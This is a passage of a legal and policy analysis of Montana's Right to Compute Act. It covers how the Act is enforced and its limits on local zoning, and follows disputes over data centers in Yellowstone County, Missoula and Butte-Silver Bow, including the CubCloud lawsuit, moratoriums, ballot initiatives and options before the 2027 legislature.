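None of the Act's seven sections sets a penalty, names an enforcement agency or creates a right to sue. Colorado's replacement law has the attorney general enforce it and treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice. In Montana, a company that objects to an ordinance would probably ask a court, under the state's general procedure, to declare the ordinance invalid and block it. Someone facing a fine could raise the Act as a defense. The infrastructure duty is harder to enforce because no official is responsible for asking to see the policy. Its main legal effect may come after an accident, if an injured person cites the missing policy as evidence of carelessness.

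The Act's place in the code adds less than it seems to. Title 2, chapter 10 concerns state agency actions that affect private property, and its older first part gives owners a right to sue. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Suit to invalidate state agency action* (2025), an owner who wins can have the agency's action declared invalid and recover attorney fees. The enrolled bill published by the Montana Legislature states that chapter 10's provisions apply to the Act, so a challenger might try to claim those fees.

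The attempt would probably fail. The right to sue covers only a state agency's failure to comply with section 2-10-105, which belongs to the older part. For that part, the Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), at 2-10-103, limits "private property" to real property such as land and water rights, and "state agency" to the executive branch. If a company sued a city over its servers, the servers would not be "private property" and the city would not be a "state agency". The Act's placement in the code does support reading it as a property law, and a court might give that some weight when it interprets the infringement clause.

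The Act binds cities, counties and agencies because state statutes outrank their rules. An agency has only the powers the law gives it, and even a Montana city with broad self-government powers may not do what state law prohibits. Courts already enforce such limits on local lawmaking. In *Treasure County v. Edlund*, the Montana Supreme Court ruled that a citizens' initiative on wind farms exceeded counties' zoning authority, according to a deputy county attorney cited by News From The States.

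Although the Act's definition of government actions includes "any law", one legislature cannot use an ordinary statute to limit what a later one may enact. If lawmakers passed a strict AI licensing law in 2027, a court would first try to read it consistently with the Act. If it could not, the newer and more specific law would normally prevail. Lawmakers could also write an exemption from the Act into the new law, or declare in its findings that it meets the Act's test.

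Appleseed AI therefore overstates the Act when it claims that Montana now requires its legislature to justify restrictions on AI with evidence. The Act gives opponents of a future bill a standard to cite in debate, and it may influence how courts read an unclear statute. To strike down a clear statute, a court would need to find that the Montana constitution itself protects computing.

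## How the law has been used and contested since April 2025

Zolnikov presented the right to compute as a personal right to use technology. But since Gianforte signed the Act, public disputes over it have mostly been about data centers, which cities and counties regulate through zoning and permits.

### Broadview and the county's doubts

In August 2025, four months after the signing, the Houston company Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data center campus near Broadview, north of Billings. The plan called for 1,100 megawatts of power generation, according to Mountain Journal. In May 2026, Quantica asked NorthWestern Energy for up to 7,235 megawatts of additional capacity, which is about 18 times the amount NorthWestern announced in 2024 for two data centers and far more than the rest of Montana uses. Quantica said it would pay for the extra power so that other customers would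 not have to.

Residents filled Yellowstone County Commission meetings with comments about water and electricity rates, Vanderby reported for Montana Free Press. Kassi Solberg, a Broadview homesteader, first petitioned the commissioners for more transparency and protection. According to Missoula Current, she said they sent her on a "wild goose chase" by proposing interim zoning that would pause data center construction in the area. She submitted signatures from landowners near the site, but she said the commissioners did not act. She then started a ballot initiative that would require approval from two-thirds of voters for any new or expanded data center in the county. More than 7,000 people signed it.

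The commissioners were unsure how much they could do themselves. "We are between a rock and a hard spot right now," Mark Morse, the commission's chair, said in September 2026. Vanderby writes that the Act had "effectively tied county commissioners' hands", but the statute doesn't go that far. It lets a county restrict a data center if the county can justify the restriction, and it names data center nuisances as one acceptable reason. But a county that can't predict whether a court will uphold a rule may decide not to adopt one, especially if it would have to pay for the lawsuit. Developers can benefit from that caution even if they never cite the Act.

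The county would have struggled to meet some of the residents' demands even without the Act. Montana's Public Service Commission sets NorthWestern's electricity rates, so a county ordinance could do little about them directly. The county has a better case on water, because a data center that polluted its neighbors' wells could well count as a nuisance.

### Missoula's ordinance and the CubCloud lawsuit

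The city of Missoula was less hesitant to restrict data centers. In July 2026, city planners told the council that the new zoning code allowed them only in heavy industrial districts and that the zoning map had none, according to Fairbanks in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*. To build a data center, a developer would have to persuade the planning commission and the council to rezone the land.

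The code still had a gap. A company could run a data center if it took up less than half of a building, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026), a summary on a Montana business news site. By late September the city was working on a new definition, as Volheim (2026), in *City of Missoula looking to amend zoning code*, reported. The council adopted it in October, closing what city staff called a "loophole", according to Weiss (2026), in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*. The new definition depends on how a business uses its equipment instead of how much floor the equipment covers. (MATR dates the change to 2025, but Weiss's report for Montana Public Radio puts it in October 2026.)

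CubCloud AI, founded in Missoula, had complied with the old rule because its computing equipment took up about 20 percent of its space. On 4 November it filed the first known lawsuit to rely on the Act, arguing that the new rules prevent it from expanding. Its two main arguments are both based on the Act's test.

One argument against the city is that it has no compelling interest. Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute, which represents CubCloud, said in a press release that Fairbanks quotes that the city "targets data centers because it considers them the wrong type of business". If that was the council's real reason, the city should lose, since disliking an industry is not an interest of the highest order. But the city can cite noise, heat and pollution, and a court might accept those reasons even if some council members also disliked data centers. The staff's talk of a loophole won't help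 the city much, because it only identifies a gap in the definition. The city still needs evidence that small data centers were harming people or were likely to.

The company's other argument is that the ordinance is too broad. Roland said its "blanket restrictions" are not narrowly tailored, because they cover CubCloud. This is probably the better argument, because the city allowed small computing operations until October, so a less restrictive rule was available. The city could also have limited noise or electricity use directly.

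On the old rule, the city can reasonably respond that floor area is a poor measure of a data center's effects, because a room packed with powerful servers can need more electricity and cooling than a much larger hall of older machines. A definition based on equipment could therefore be more accurate. That would justify changing the definition, but not necessarily excluding every business that meets the new one. CubCloud's 20 percent figure has the same weakness as floor area. It shows that the company is mostly not a server hall, but it doesn't measure noise at the property line. Noise measurements there would be better evidence for either side.

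The city might also argue that it has not banned data centers, since an owner can apply for rezoning. A court might give that argument little weight if the map still has no heavy industrial land and the council is free to refuse applications. Council member Kristen Jordan was preparing a proposal for a two-year moratorium on data centers in heavy industrial zones. Because the map has no such zones, the moratorium would mainly block owners from using rezoning to build data centers, which would further weaken the city's argument.

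City Attorney Ryan Sudbury said the city would defend the zoning change if CubCloud served it with the lawsuit. As of 10 November, the city had not responded in court. The case could produce the first ruling on how to read the Act's infringement clause, and that reading alone could defeat CubCloud's claim under the Act.

### Missoula County's slower approach

Missoula County, which governs the land outside the city, had already barred new or expanded data centers for up to a year. Its commissioners unanimously approved the interim zoning on 9 July 2026, and all thirty members of the public who spoke supported it.

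Krambu, an Idaho company, had prompted the moratorium by proposing an AI data center that would use up to 29 megawatts at an old mill site in Bonner. The property's owner withdrew his support that week after hearing the public's concerns, according to *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026). A cryptocurrency mine in the same industrial park had caused complaints about noise and energy use between 2017 and 2020. In 2021 the county responded by limiting such mines and data centers to industrial zones and requiring them to recycle electronic waste and obtain new renewable energy.

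Interim zoning gives Missoula County some protection under the Act, although a year-long halt is a severe restriction. To adopt it, the county had to identify an emergency and begin a study within 30 days to verify that emergency. The county can extend the moratorium only once, for another year, after a hearing. John Hart, a county attorney, said the county has no authority to prohibit data centers permanently. In November the commissioners accepted the completed study and told staff to draft new rules (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*). The study gives the county evidence to cite if a developer demands proof that its rules are "demonstrably necessary."

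The study may not solve the county's main legal problem. The resolution lists noise, vibration, heat, air quality, water and energy use as reasons for the emergency, but planning director Karen Hughes said the main issues were energy and water. She said a 37-megawatt data center would need as much backup generation as all of Missoula's households. Noise from those generators could be a nuisance, but the amount of electricity a data center uses is much harder to classify as one, so a limit on energy use would need some other justification. The 2021 renewable energy requirement could face the same difficulty if a developer challenged it under the Act.

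### Ballot initiatives that turned on other laws

Butte-Silver Bow, a combined city and county, had an initiative much like Solberg's. Denise Kelly, a real estate broker, founded 406 People First after the Washington company Sabey proposed a data center there. Both initiatives would have required two-thirds of voters to approve each new or expanded data center in a special election. Each needed signatures from 15 percent of registered voters to reach the ballot.

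| | Yellowstone County | Butte-Silver Bow |
|---|---|---|
| Project that prompted the initiative | Quantica's Broadview campus | Sabey's data center, which the company dropped in May 2026 |
| Signatures required | 16,560 | 3,652 |
| Signatures collected | More than 7,000 | More than 4,500 |
| Main legal dispute | County authority, then the deadline | The deadline |

On 7 July, Deputy County Attorney Steve Williams told Yellowstone County's commissioners that *Treasure County v. Edlund*, the Montana Supreme Court's decision on a wind farm initiative, was "almost directly on point". The commissioners voted unanimously to ask a court whether the data center initiative was legal. The county's lawsuit argued that the initiative "exceeds the county's statutory authority", according to KXLF's *Broadview citizens still pursuing to have voters approve data centers*. That phrase could include the limits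 in the Right to Compute Act, but Williams based his explanation on *Edlund*, which would have been an obstacle even if the Act had never passed.

Solberg called the commission's move "Big Government at its most obvious". In August a judge refused to let her keep gathering signatures, likely ending the initiative's chances of reaching the November ballot, according to KBZK's *Judge rules deadline has passed for signatures for Yellowstone County data-center measure* (2026). She had collected fewer than half the signatures she needed, so the Act isn't the reason that initiative stalled.

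Organizers then proposed a different initiative, which would require the county to disclose its employees' communications with the data center industry "immediately" and to produce electronic copies. On 6 October the commissioners voted 3–0 to seek a court ruling on that initiative too (Tollefson, 2026, *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center*). The Act has little bearing on this requirement, because disclosing a county employee's emails does not stop anyone from using a computer.

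The Butte-Silver Bow case concerned election procedure and did not depend on anyone's right to compute. Officials rejected more than 4,500 signatures because of a disputed deadline, and 406 People First sued, according to Thompson (2026), in *Butte activist group sues county, seeks right to vote*. The group had more signatures than it needed, although some might have proved invalid. In August a district judge temporarily stopped the county from changing the deadline retroactively, according to Drew (2026), in *Citizens group gets temporary reprieve in Butte-Silver Bow data center lawsuit*.

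The Act would matter more if voters adopted one of these election requirements. A developer could argue that requiring a two-thirds vote for every data center, however small or quiet, is not narrowly tailored to any purpose. Voters could reject a project for any reason, including reasons the Act does not allow a council to use. Supporters of the initiative might reply that the Act covers only measures "enacted by a government entity" and that voters enacted this one. But county officials would have to enforce the requirement by refusing permits, and the Act covers permits.

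### The argument over local control

Critics object to the Act partly because the legislature also extended tax cuts for data centers in 2025. *Uncommon Ground*, an opinion column in the Flathead Beacon, cites an 85 percent property tax break and complains that lawmakers "severely restricted" local governments' ability to ban data centers while encouraging the industry to come. The column treats the restriction as more settled than it is, since no court has yet decided how far the Act limits zoning.

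The Act's defenders can cite its nuisance exception. In criticizing Missoula, Roland assumes that a city may use a narrower rule to protect people from excessive noise, light and pollution. Zolnikov also said, while the bill was pending, that narrow restrictions should follow.

The nuisance exception is a good answer to people who want a data center's fans to be quieter, but it does not satisfy people who want their community to decide whether to have a data center at all, because the Act was meant to stop local governments from refusing without a very strong reason. Supporters see that as protecting landowners from hostile neighbors. Solberg also talks about limiting government, but she thinks the neighbors are the ones who need protection.

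A March 2026 poll suggests that many Montanans' concerns about data centers fall outside the exception. News From The States reported that 76 percent of the registered voters polled expected building data centers in Montana to have a negative effect on electricity prices, 69 percent on water availability and 68 percent on grid reliability. Voters were more divided about the economy, with 40 percent expecting a positive effect and 35 percent a negative one.

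The University of Montana's *2026 Montana Statewide Survey Key Findings* (2026) reports a sample of 515 voters and a margin of error of 4.32 percentage points, so the gap on the economy is too small to mean much. The concern about prices is far outside that margin. But these questions were about the effects of data centers, so the answers do not show how many voters would repeal the Act or give counties more power.

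### The 2027 legislature

The legislature meets every two years, so early 2027 is its first regular chance to change the Act. The Northern Plains Resource Council wants a two-year statewide pause on data centers while the state writes rules for them. The Act would be a smaller obstacle to that pause than to a local one, because the legislature can override its own statute.

They could also keep the Act but add electricity costs and water supply to its list of compelling interests. This would give counties a clear basis for regulating the effects that worry voters most, though counties would still have to show that each rule was narrowly tailored. Exempting zoning from the Act would restore much more local power and remove most of the Act's value to data center developers.

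The legislature might instead limit local government further. Missoula County Commissioner Josh Slotnick said the legislature has "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done". He expects AI companies to lobby lawmakers and has urged residents to organize in Helena as they did in Missoula.

### Similar proposals in other states

When Montana enacted its law, MultiState described a "small movement in the states" to establish a right to compute. The constitutional amendment that Ammon proposed in New Hampshire would be harder to correct than Montana's Act, because voters would have to approve another amendment. Montana's lawmakers can rewrite the Act in an ordinary session if the CubCloud case shows that it protects data centers more than they intended.

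Lawmakers who copy Montana's statute will also have to decide whether to keep its exception for data center nuisances. Without that exception, a city could still defend a noise limit, but it would have to convince a court that protecting residents' sleep is a compelling interest.
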